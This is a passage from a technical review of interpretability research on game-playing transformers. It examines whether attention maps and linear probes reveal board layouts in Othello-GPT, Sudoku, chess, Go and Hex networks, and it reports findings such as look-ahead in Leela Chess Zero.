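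If a head's map were exactly the same for every game, it would contain no information about the position in any of them. It would also limit what the head could compute. Let $X$ be the residual stream with one row for each move, $A$ the attention map, and $W_{OV}$ the output-value part of the head. Leaving aside normalisation, the head's output is

$$A\,X\,W_{OV}.$$

The attention map $A$ mixes the rows of the residual stream, which stand for moves, while the matrix $W_{OV}$ mixes the columns, which encode the board. If $A$ never changes, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the stream, and a weighted sum cannot compute flips in general.

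The MLP layers would then have to compute the flips, and He et al. traced one case in which they did. Attention combined three features for three consecutive moves on a line with information about who had made them. The second layer's MLP responded to this combination by marking the middle disc as flipped.

### Rows and columns without squares

After ten moves of Othello, an attention map is a triangle of 55 weights, with a row and a column for each move. The board has 14 discs and 50 empty squares. The empty squares have no row or column, although every legal next move is to one of them. The four centre squares never get a row or column because the vocabulary has no tokens for them. Neighbouring squares such as f5 and f6 are adjacent on the map only if the players filled them on consecutive moves.

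Researchers can draw attention weights on a board by looking up the square for each move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* does this for the first 24 moves of a game, shading each disc by the weight it receives from the latest move. The researchers supplied the grid in these drawings, as Li and colleagues did for their latent saliency maps. The shading groups discs by who placed them, and in two of the heads it highlights complementary halves of the discs.

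After a few flips in Othello, who played on each square is a poor guide to who owns it. Garg's baseline that ignored flips was right on only about 65% of occupied squares.

### Two boards with one map

Two short openings show how the same attention map can occur with different boards. In f5, f6, d3, f4 and in f5, f4, d3, f6, Black plays f5 and then d3, while White plays f4 and f6 in opposite orders. After four moves, the boards differ only at e5, where the disc is white after the first opening and black after the second.

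Suppose that a mine head updates the stream at move 4 with a weight of 0.25 on move 1 and 0.75 on move 3. These numbers are invented, but the heads typically give more weight to recent moves. The row of the map is the same for both openings. Drawing the weights on a board doesn't distinguish the openings either, because moves 1 and 3 are f5 and d3 in both. The disc that differs is on a centre square, which can't appear on the map.

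The head's output is

$$o_4 = 0.25\,v_1 + 0.75\,v_3,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_3$ are the values at the two moves. The value $v_1$ is the same in both openings because nothing has happened yet except f5. By move 3, however, the stream may contain information about White's first move, which was f6 in one game and f4 in the other. If a prime marks the second opening, the outputs differ by

$$o_4 - o'_4 = 0.75\,(v_3 - v'_3).$$

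The whole difference comes from the values.

Suppose that the head copies one number for each square, +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and that earlier layers have computed these colours correctly. The head must then be in the second layer or later, because the values in the first layer contain only the moves and their places in the list.

| Square | Opening | Colour after move 1 | Colour after move 3 | Head's output | Colour after move 4 |
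|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5 | f5, f6, d3, f4 | black | white | −0.5 | white |
| e5 | f5, f4, d3, f6 | black | black | +1 | black |
| d4 | either | white | black | +0.5 | black |
| f5 | either | black | black | +1 | white |

The sign of the output is right for e5 in both openings, and for d4. It is wrong for f5, because White's latest move flipped that disc and the head copies only older information. An MLP layer would have to correct the sign. The map also gives f5 a weight of 0.25 in a head that attends to Black's moves, although the disc now belongs to White.

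The network encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. After moves 1 and 3, White was about to play, so a black disc was "yours". After move 4, Black is about to play, and the same disc is "mine". A mine head has to swap the two labels as it copies, while a theirs head can copy them unchanged. The attention map doesn't show this either. In the extreme case, which Wen and colleagues proved for strings of brackets, a network can predict perfectly with completely flat attention maps if its value vectors carry the necessary information.

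### Renaming the squares

A more general argument shows that no attention map can establish the layout of the board unless someone supplies the names of the squares. Suppose that somebody shuffles the 60 words in the vocabulary, so that each move $m$ gets a new word $\pi(m)$. They also move each row of the embedding table $E$ to match, so that

$$E'_{\pi(m)} = E_m,$$

and rearrange the output scores in the same way. The network now receives a game in the new words. Its starting vector at move $t$, where $p_t$ is the position embedding, is

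$$E'_{\pi(m_t)} + p_t = E_{m_t} + p_t,$$

exactly as before. Every query, key and attention weight computed from these vectors is also the same. Only the names attached to the final probabilities have changed.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) states this result as a lemma about language models in general and uses it in an argument about text read backwards. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) proves a broader version, which also allows the numbers inside each vector to be reordered.

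The 60 move names can be shuffled in about $8 \times 10^{81}$ ways, nearly all of which scatter neighbouring squares across the board. The same attention maps are compatible with every shuffle. Chawla and colleagues showed that a network can also learn the game from scratch with shuffled names.

Renaming leaves the residual stream unchanged, just as it does attention maps, and a probe assigns a colour to e5 only because a researcher trained it on labelled examples of e5. Those labels let the probe find the colour because the stream contains it, whereas labelling a striped map shows where the players moved, which was already in the input.

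### What the heads copy

Researchers have to examine the output-value part of an attention head to find the board in it. Chiu and colleagues tried this in a one-layer network by computing the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ for each head. Mostly positive eigenvalues would suggest that a head copies moves, making the network more likely to repeat them. That would be a mistake in Othello because nobody can play on the same square twice. They found about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The matrices looked random, and they could not explain why.

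One possible explanation is that eigenvalues show how a matrix acts on vectors whose direction it preserves. A head that turns "this move was F5" into "F5 is occupied" may read from one direction and write to another, and the eigenvalues don't show what either direction represents. Nanda and colleagues had more success comparing the output with probe directions, which showed them that first-layer heads record which squares are occupied.

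The thesis project used probe directions to test what the student called the previous colour circuit. In this proposed circuit, mine and theirs heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions in the game, with more weight on recent ones, and the MLP layers then add the new disc and the latest flips. The student measured how reading "mine", "yours" or "flipped" at an earlier move affected the colour the heads wrote. "Flipped" had the largest effect, so the copied colour should be close to the one the disc took when it last flipped.

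In one game, for example, the network represented D3 as "yours" at position 19 before the second layer's attention heads ran, and as "mine" afterwards. The student traced the change mainly to position 16, where D3 had flipped. Attention seems to have corrected a mistake by combining evidence from several moves.

In a broader test, the student removed everything from the residual stream in 64,000 games except its average and the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". On occupied squares, the attention layers' output then gave the same colour as in an ordinary run 81.8% of the time. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square. It was still 76.8% when the student kept only the average and the "flipped" direction.

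These figures measure agreement with the real attention layers, which can themselves be wrong about the board. There are only two colours to choose from, so guessing would be right about half the time. The student forgot to include the direction for a newly placed disc, which may have lowered the score. The student also describes the circuit as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

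The same project found that heads in the first four layers copy colours for different regions of the board. Two heads may therefore have the same stripes in their attention maps but copy colours for different squares. The maps don't show this spatial division because it is in the output-value part of the heads.

He and colleagues followed one case in more detail. They chose the strongest feature in the third layer's attention output after the eighth move of a random game. It described six squares at once, and its three largest contributions came from three different moves:

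- Move 6, by White, supplied a white disc on d2.
- Move 7, by Black, supplied a diagonal line of three black discs.
- Move 8, by White, supplied the fact that one of Black's discs had just turned white.

One head copied the information from White's two moves, and another copied it from Black's. So a single weight on move 7 carried the colours of three discs. These three contributions were a small part of the feature's total activation, but He and colleagues say that most of the other contributions repeated the same or similar information.

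He and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement could lead to illegal moves. Heads may copy colours that are out of date, like the black f5 in the invented example, and the network then relies on newer information to outweigh them. If the newer information fails to outweigh them, the network has the wrong board and could make an illegal move.

Even a move's attention to itself can carry most of the information about the board. In another experiment, the student replaced the residual stream just before the last MLP layer with the sum of the stream after the first layer and the output of the last attention layer. Anything that layers 2 to 7 had added could then reach the last MLP only through that attention layer. The share of illegal top choices rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, which is still very low.

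The last attention layer must therefore have passed on nearly everything the MLP needed. Most of this probably came from the current position, since Brodjian and colleagues found that blocking access to earlier moves from layer 7 onward hardly affected the predictions. An attention map would show this only as a dark cell on the diagonal.

### A head that tracks one square

The most complete account of a single head comes from a short research project on six-by-six Othello. The network had eight layers with eight heads each, and used 256 numbers at each position. One head in the third layer had an unusual attention map, with its weight on the move to D5 if either player had already made it, and otherwise on the first move of the game.

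The researcher trained one probe to identify the latest move at each position and another to identify the first position. The head's query, key, value and output matrices were confusing when viewed one at a time, because each head has 32 internal dimensions that can combine in many ways. The researcher then multiplied the query and key matrices together, and the output and value matrices together, and applied the probe directions to both sides of each product.

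The query-key part gave a high score to a move to D5 and a lower one to the first position, which explained the attention map. The output-value part produced "D5 is not empty" for a move to D5 and "D5 is empty" for the first position. So the head records whether anyone has played on D5. The direction for D5 alone accounted for more than half of the variance in the head's output.

It isn't clear why the network needs this head, since its first layer has already computed which squares are empty. The researcher did not test the network without the head, so its effect on the predictions is unknown. The query-key and output-value pictures also became clear only after the researcher multiplied the first-position direction by ten.

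This head helps to interpret the "first heads" in the larger network, which attend to the first move. Until someone plays on D5, it attends to the first move exactly as they do, and doing so records that D5 is still empty. At least some heads that seem inactive may therefore be recording that a particular move has not yet been played.

The head's map also shows a fact about the board, but only to someone who knows which square each move was to and compares several games. Without the square labels, a reader would see the head attend to the seventh move in one game and the twentieth in another for no apparent reason.

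### Chess moves as pairs of squares

Chess notation probably doesn't make the board easier to find in attention maps. In the chess model that Toshniwal's team trained, each move takes two tokens, for the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The same square can come up many times in a game, and any kind of piece can move there, so a square's token alone doesn't identify the piece on it.

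In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar ran this model on the first 20 tokens of 1,000 human games. They averaged each head's maps over all the games, which gave one 20-by-20 pattern for each of the model's 144 heads, and named the most common patterns.

| Pattern | Heads | What the head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Big checkers | 20 | All earlier moves by one of the players |
| Columns | 7 | Either all starting squares or all destinations |
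| Window pane | 7 | For example, White's earlier destinations when White's next destination is due, and everything about equally at other times |
| Checkers | 3 | Earlier starting squares when a starting square is due, and earlier destinations when a destination is due |

The 37 heads in the table are about a quarter of the total, and 32 of them are in the first seven layers. The big-checkers heads resemble the "mine" and "theirs" heads in Othello, but their stripes are two tokens wide because each move takes two tokens.

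The names of the patterns can mislead readers who are looking for a chessboard. Each cell of a "checkers" pattern stands for a pair of places in the list of moves, and the pattern looks chequered because the list alternates between starting squares and destinations.

The method also could not have found much geometry, because averaging over games removes almost everything that depends on particular squares. The fifth token, for example, is the starting square of White's second move, which may be g1 in one game and b1 in another. Three heads in the last layer had blurred averages, and Davis and Sukthankar suggest that these heads depend heavily on the position. If so, averaging hides the patterns in the heads most likely to reveal something about the board.

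### Spatial facts that labels can bring out

Labels can add a lot to an attention map, as maze-solving networks show. The input to these networks lists the connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each connection. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that some first-layer heads attend from each semicolon to one of the two cells just before it, either one or three tokens back.

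The choice between the two tends to follow the cells' parity, which alternates like the dark and light squares of a chessboard. One head prefers even cells and two others prefer odd ones, though the choice looks irregular on a map without the cells' coordinates. Because neighbouring cells always differ in parity, the heads together can collect both ends of every connection. In a second network the pattern was much weaker, and heads seemed to specialise by parity only within certain regions of the maze.

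*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) also describes "adjacency heads" that seem to help the network find a valid next cell. Mazes are an easier case than Othello, though, because the input lists which cells are connected, while an Othello network has to learn from the games which squares lie on a line.

A researcher could look for similar preferences in Othello-GPT by sorting attention weights by square. Let $a_{t,s}$ be the weight that move $t$ gives to an earlier move $s$ in one game, and $\bar a_{t,s}$ the head's average weight for those two move numbers over many games. For each pair of squares $i$ and $j$, the researcher would compute

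$$B_{ij} = \text{average of } (a_{t,s} - \bar a_{t,s}) \text{ over all cases where } m_t = i \text{ and } m_s = j.$$

Subtracting the average removes the stripes and leaves any extra attention to particular squares. A head that attends strongly to D5 would have high values wherever $j$ is D5. If a head attended more to earlier moves along the lines where the latest disc might capture, the values for one square $i$ would form a star around it when drawn on a board.

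Most heads probably have only weak preferences of this kind, because the maps vary so little between games. A clear star would be good evidence that a head's query-key part has learned which squares lie on a line. But it would show where the head tends to attend over thousands of games, and the colours of the discs in any one game would still have to come from the values.

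## Where the two-dimensional layout does appear

In Othello-GPT, the board's two-dimensional layout appears in the directions that probes use for different squares, but not in the striped attention maps. Attention maps can show the layout in networks whose input positions are squares, and in one network that reads moves, which was trained on Sudoku.

### A grid in the probe weights

A linear probe has separate vectors for each square, so researchers can check whether squares that are close on the board have similar vectors. Li and colleagues did this for their linear and two-layer probes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to plot each square as a dot, then joined the dots of neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the plot looked something like the board's grid, although the moves and the probe's labels contain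 no explicit information about which squares are neighbours.

Probes on an untrained network also produced a grid, though a "somewhat jumbled" one. Li and colleagues suggest that the grid may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. A probe that predicts the colour of e6 from the traces of moves in an untrained network will probably give some weight to moves on d6 and e7, because those moves affect the chance of a flip on e6. The probe for e7 will use many of the same moves, so the two vectors overlap even though the network has learned nothing. A grid in the probe weights is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the board's layout unless the grid becomes much clearer with training, and the plots don't measure how much clearer it becomes.

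Chawla and colleagues instead measured how stable probe directions are across games. They trained one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, then fitted a separate linear probe for each game. In early and late layers, the cosine similarity between matching directions was about 0.95, and rotating one whole set to fit the other raised it by at most about 0.05. The directions in those layers therefore hardly depend on which game the probe was fitted to. But this test compares each square's direction only with the same square's direction in the other game, so it doesn't show whether neighbouring squares have similar directions.

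### Separate vectors for squares and colours

An ordinary linear probe for Othello has 192 directions, three for each square, and its design doesn't relate one square's directions to another's. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tests whether a probe can read the same board using one vector for each square and one for each of the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The idea comes from Paul Smolensky's 1990 proposal for how neural networks might store symbolic structures.

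Let $r_s$ be the vector for square $s$, $f_c$ the vector for label $c$, and $y(s)$ the label that square $s$ has on the current board. The product $r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}$ is a small table that ties the square to its label, and the whole board is the sum of these tables:

$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}.$$

The probe learns the square vectors, the label vectors and a matrix that turns the 512 activations into $B$. It then scores each label for each square,

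$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c,$$

and picks the label with the highest score.

An invented example with two squares shows the arithmetic. Let e5 have the vector (1, 0) and its neighbour f5 the vector (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. Let "mine" be (1, 1), "yours" (1, −1) and "empty" (−1, 0). If e5 is "mine" and f5 is "yours", then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.4\\0.8&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

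To change f5 to "mine", a researcher adds $r_{f5}(f_{\text{mine}} - f_{\text{yours}})^{\top}$ to $B$. The table gives the scores before and after.

| Square | Stage | Mine | Yours | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5 | before | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| f5 | before | 1.2 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| e5 | after | 3.2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| f5 | after | 3.2 | 0 | −1.6 |

The probe classifies both squares correctly each time. But because the square vectors overlap, the disc on f5 raises the score for "yours" on e5, and the edit to f5 also changes the scores for e5. If the vectors had been perpendicular, the scores for e5 would have been 2, 0 and −1 throughout.

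On the seventh layer of Othello-GPT, a probe of this kind reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. It has about 57,000 parameters, compared with 98,000 for the ordinary linear probe. It was less accurate with only one number per label, so the square vectors alone can't account for its accuracy.

The researchers also compared their probe with an ordinary one compressed to the same number of parameters, which was only 85% accurate. They conclude that the squares and colours have a shared structure that simple compression doesn't capture. The comparison favours their probe, though, because it reads 104 numbers (52 times 2) from the residual stream, while the compressed probe reads 80. They also trained their probe at its final size but didn't retrain the other after compressing it. At 120 numbers, the compressed probe was also 99% accurate.

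### What the square vectors look like

When the researchers plotted the 64 square vectors in three dimensions, the squares formed a saddle, with the rows in order along its upper curve and the columns in order along its lower one. In a similar plot of the label vectors, one axis separated "empty" from the other two labels and a second separated "mine" from "yours".

To measure the layout, they found the vectors nearest to each square's vector, taking as many as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, including diagonal ones, whereas a random choice would give about 10%. Most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

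They then tested how well the distance between two squares, counted in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors across all 2,016 pairs. Distance explained 54% of the variance. Two other probes served as controls. The first was trained on real Othello boards, but with a random vector for each square-and-label pair in place of the network's own encoding, and distance explained 24%. The second was trained on boards whose colours were random, and distance explained 3%, which is about what chance would give because the method fits 63 separate averages to the 2,016 pairs.

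The jumbled grid suggested that correlations between discs on real boards can produce part of the layout in a probe, whatever the network has learned, and the 24% confirms this. The remaining gap is better evidence that Othello-GPT encodes nearby squares in related directions. The paper doesn't report the same measurement on an untrained Othello-GPT, which would have been the closest match to the earlier plots.

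The layout also depends on the probe's size. With 64 numbers per square, the probe can reproduce the ordinary linear probe by giving every square an independent vector. The researchers saw the same effect in a version with separate vectors for rows and columns. When each vector had eight numbers, the eight row vectors were almost perpendicular, so the first row was no closer to the second than to the last. Neighbouring squares share directions only when the probe has too few numbers to give every square an independent vector.

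Even then, the probe's readings don't fix the angles between the vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(A r_s)^{\top}\,(A^{-\top}B)\,f_c = r_s^{\top} B f_c,$$

so a probe could stretch or skew all its square vectors, adjust $B$ to compensate, and give the same answers. The similarities therefore depend partly on how training happens to settle, and they mean more as a comparison between probes trained in the same way than as measurements of the network.

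Swapping one label vector for another, as in the example, leaves almost no errors in the predicted moves, but so does editing with ordinary linear probe vectors. The success of the swaps therefore doesn't show that the network stores squares and colours separately, and the paper makes no such claim. A harder test would be to train the probe without one combination, such as "yours" on e6, then build that combination's direction from the e6 and "yours" vectors and check whether an edit with it still works.

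### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, describe a network that reads moves and whose attention maps do show parts of a grid. They trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a program that solves Sudoku puzzles. Each token is a placement, such as "9 in row 3, column 5", and there are 729 in all, one for each digit in each cell. The clues come first, then a marker for their end, then the solution. The network solves 97.5% of test puzzles.

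Kniazev and Fijalkow first probed for the digit in each cell, as one would probe each square in Othello, and accuracy reached only about 80%. The rules of Sudoku refer to whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or three-by-three box, and probes for this were perfect in the middle layers.

The perfect score doesn't show that the network computed much. A digit can appear only once in a row, so the number of clues that place a 7 in row 3 is always one or zero. The answer is therefore a linear function of the input, so it fails the test that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed for a "learned" world model. But the digit in a cell is just as easy to get from the clues, and the network did not keep it in such a readable form, so training seems to have determined which facts the network keeps.

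Another set of probes, for whether a digit is still possible in a cell, also has a regular geometry. If the direction for a cell were the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for its row, column and box, two cells that share one of these would have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and two cells that share two would have 2/3. The measured averages at layer 6 were about 0.33 and 0.65, and cells that share none were close to zero. In this geometry, two cells at opposite ends of a row are as close as two cells that share only a box.

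Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged each head's attention weights from the end-of-clues marker over 6,400 puzzles and drew them on the nine-by-nine grid. Many heads in the middle layers concentrated on one box, or on three boxes side by side or stacked. These heads' outputs lowered the scores of digits already present in the region and raised those of absent digits.

They confirmed this for three heads by replacing each head's output at the marker with its average over many puzzles. They then measured how the scores of illegal placements changed, both in the head's own region and in another region of the same kind.

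| Head | Its region | Change there | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing the corresponding head makes an illegal placement 2.6 to 5.4 times as likely relative to a placement whose score stays the same. The test supports the reading of these three maps, but it removes everything the head contributes at the marker, not just what it copies from its region.

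The network singles out individual cells only at the end, and its final choice of cell depends on neurons rather than attention heads. In the last MLP layer, 91 neurons each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left, and together they cover all 81 cells. In positions with two such cells, switching off the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of the correct placement there by 0.59 on average and hardly affected the score of the other.

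A clue in Sudoku never changes, and its effect depends only on its digit and its cell, so a head can usefully attend to the same region in every puzzle. In Othello, a disc's colour keeps changing, so information about who moved and how recently is more useful. Even in Sudoku, Kniazev and Fijalkow had to supply the grid to draw the maps. Swapping two rows within a band of boxes also leaves the rules unchanged, so learning the order of those rows would help the network little, but it can learn which cells share a row, column or box.

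### Chess networks that read squares

Some chess networks take the current board position as input, with one token for each of the 64 squares, including empty ones. Attention is bidirectional, and each head's attention map has 64 rows and 64 columns. Each row gives the weights from one square to all 64 squares, so researchers can draw it directly as a chessboard.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, looked at such maps from a network with 243 million parameters. They report that most heads follow the movement of one piece, attending from each square to those a knight, bishop, rook or king could reach. The heads keep these patterns even when no such piece is left on the board. Other heads are more unusual:

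- One always attends to the opponent's queen.
- One attends to squares of the same colour, light or dark, as the square it starts from.
- One spreads its weight about evenly over the opponent's pieces.
- One attends to the pieces that can move to the square in question. Heads of this kind appear only in the second half of the network, perhaps because they need information that earlier layers gather.

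The fixed patterns make sense given the network's design. Its score for how much square $i$ attends to square $j$ is

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q + a^Q_{ij})(x_j W_K + a^K_{ij})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $a^Q_{ij}$ and $a^K_{ij}$ are vectors that the network learns for that particular pair of squares. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term, $a^Q_{ij} (a^K_{ij})^{\top}$, that doesn't involve the pieces at all. Training can use it to store a fixed table of knight moves. Monroe and Chalmers show eight chosen heads and didn't switch any off, so their maps don't establish what the network uses these heads for.

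Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, separate the two influences more explicitly. Each attention score is the usual product of query and key plus a bias:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_m c_m T^{(m)}_{ij}.$$

The templates $T^{(m)}$ are learned tables with one number for every pair of squares, and the whole network shares them. Each head mixes them with its own weights $c_m$, which it computes from a compressed summary of the board. In one example, the querying square is c1, which holds a white rook. The product part of the score highlights important pieces, and the bias highlights squares a rook's move away. Together they highlight a pinned black knight on c5.

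The researchers used 30,000 positions from online games to measure how similar the rows of each part are. They compared rows for the same square in different positions, then rows for different squares in the same position.

| Average correlation | Bias | Product of query and key |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Same position, different squares | 0.005 | 0.816 |

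So the bias depends mostly on the square, while the product depends mostly on the position. In a given position, the product directs attention from nearly every square to the same few pieces, and the bias adds the geometry.

The bias isn't completely fixed, however. In one head, it covers many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game, when kings become more active. The correlations support this description better than a few selected pictures would, but the researchers removed no heads and call their interpretability results preliminary. They also trained small networks with simpler position encodings, which played worse. This shows that the bias as a whole is useful, but doesn't show what any one map contributes.

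### Attention maps in Go and Hex

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, drew attention maps for Go and for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one Go position, a head attends only to white stones that will survive to the end of the game, which are scattered over the whole board. Another head highlights territory that neither player has secured. A third attends to a group of three black stones and to the distant stone they can reach by escaping a ladder, a long zigzag chase across the board. One Hex map highlights only the stones that form a winning connection.

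Ju and colleagues chose these pictures from different heads and layers and tested none of the heads. Their network also alternates attention with convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring points, so a large weight on a stone may reflect the group around it rather than the stone alone.

The evidence about the network as a whole is stronger. A probe that predicted whether a ladder would succeed was right 80% of the time on this network, compared with 59% on one that used only convolutions. Attention therefore seems to help with long-range patterns, whether or not the heads in the pictures are responsible.

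### Testing a single attention weight

The most thorough test of a map over squares comes from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They tested whether the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, considers future moves when run without its usual search. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a much weaker one does not.

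In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change elsewhere on the board that spoils the winning move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

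Doing this in layer 10 at the destination of the third move, counting both players' moves, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

The twelfth head in layer 12 seemed to carry this information back to the first move. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights ran from the first move's destination to the third move's. In the example, g6 would attend to h4. When Jenner and colleagues set that weight to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all the head's other weights had a much smaller effect.

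They also found that, of the network's 360 heads, 22 follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. To test these heads, they blocked other squares from reading the third move's destination, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. They left the link to that piece's starting square intact, so the network could still consider the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

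These experiments show that the network depends on specific spatial connections in its attention maps, at least in difficult positions. The average result for the single weight does not hold for all the puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the first move is a sacrifice. In the other 17%, removing the head's remaining 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one weight, so the head may have a different function there.

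### How much of the layout the networks were given

A spatial pattern in an attention map is weaker evidence of learning if the network was given the board's layout. The networks differ in how much information about the layout they were given.

| Network | Help with the layout | Test of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | none beyond a separate token for each digit in each cell | switching off three heads |
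| Monroe and Chalmers's chess network | a position for each square and learnable vectors for each pair of squares | inspection only |
| Chessformer | a position for each square and learnable templates over pairs of squares | correlations and inspection |
| Leela | a position for each square and a list of the squares a piece could reach from it | removing single weights and groups of weights |
| Go and Hex | a position for each point, relative positions, and convolutions over neighbouring points | inspection only |

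All the networks except the Sudoku one also receive the current board, so their maps are no evidence that a transformer can work out a board from a list of moves.

Leela had the most direct help with chess moves. Each square's input includes 64 binary values that mark the squares some piece could reach from there in one move. These values don't identify the piece, so the network still had to learn to separate knight moves from bishop and rook moves, but it didn't have to learn which squares a move can connect. The two designs by Monroe and his co-authors don't include these values, so their knight and bishop patterns must come from training, although both networks have parameters for every pair of squares, which make such patterns easy to store.

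A network with only one learned vector per square has less help in learning the board's geometry. Monroe and Chalmers trained a small network of this kind, and it matched the moves in their test games 57.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the same network with vectors for pairs of squares. It evidently learned a good deal about how pieces move. But all the attention maps they show come from the large network, so it is unclear whether knight-shaped maps also form without the pair vectors.

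## Do the findings hold for other games and other rules?

Othello is unusually convenient for this research. Discs never move or leave the board, each move is a single token identifying the square where the disc is placed, and a short program can generate twenty million random games. In chess and checkers, pieces move and are captured, and the notation often omits part of what happened. Researchers have trained networks on both games, and have also changed Othello's rules and vocabulary to test which results still hold.

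### Chess from the moves alone

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* uses notation that doesn't name the piece that moves, so a model has to track each piece from its starting square to determine where that piece is.

The team tested this by adding a letter for the piece type to a random share of the moves in training. They gave the model a game without letters, followed by a single N, and checked whether it named the square of a knight that could move. In another test, they entered a piece's square and checked whether the model named a legal destination. They used 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into new games and left out pawns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, both for the piece that moved next in the real game and for other pieces that could have moved.

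| Training games | Square, piece moved next | Square, other piece | Destination, piece moved next | Destination, other piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 80.4 |
| 50,000 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 94.9 | 87.9 |
| 200,000 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 93.1 |

The model learned where pieces stand before it learned where they may go. It did worst on destinations for pieces that the players didn't move, probably because those pieces often had no sensible move and good games contain few senseless moves. The letters also helped it learn. Without them, the model trained on 15,000 games named a legal destination for the piece moved next only 74.0% of the time, although the letters no longer gave an advantage by 200,000 games.

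The model also relied on moves from much earlier in the game. When the team limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, the share of legal destinations fell from 92.9% to 86.0% for a model trained on 50,000 games without letters. A rook can stay in place for thirty moves, so its last move may fall outside that limit.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied the internals of transformers trained on chess. He trained two networks, with eight and sixteen layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the championship Othello collection. The networks read ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. Over 99.5% of their moves were legal, and none of 100 sampled games matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

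Linear probes with separate weights for White's and Black's moves classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one. On untrained networks they scored about 75%, since many squares are empty or still hold their original piece, so training removed 96 to 98% of the errors. These results show that a network doesn't need random games to represent the board accurately if it has enough human games, a question the championship Othello model had left open.

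Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's internal representation of the board. He found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square, and sampled five new moves. Over 5,000 positions, the share of moves that were legal without the piece rose from 41% to 92% in the larger network. As with the later chess edits by Davis and colleagues, an edit that only made the network's top move less likely could also raise this share.

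The edited network's illegal moves help answer that objection. Only 85.4% of its moves were legal on the real board, compared with 92% on the altered one, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece removed, such as a queen's move to the square where a pawn still stood on the real board. Suppressing one move wouldn't produce such moves, and the unedited network makes an illegal move only about once in a thousand.

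Human games also contain information about the players. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. To change the network's estimate of skill, Karvonen took its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to its activations during play. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, this raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. But when each game began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe had classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled, so the network probably played badly because it was predicting how weak players would continue.

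### A conflicting result in chess

Balogh and Jelasity, by contrast, conclude that in most of their 24 chess networks, the board that probes read has no causal role in the predictions. One opponent they played against the networks chose whichever legal move would make the probe most wrong about the board. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it drew an illegal reply in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. They also found that the change in activations that would improve the probe's board was almost perpendicular to the change that would improve the next-token prediction. Training a network to predict both the board and the next token hardly reduced its illegal moves.

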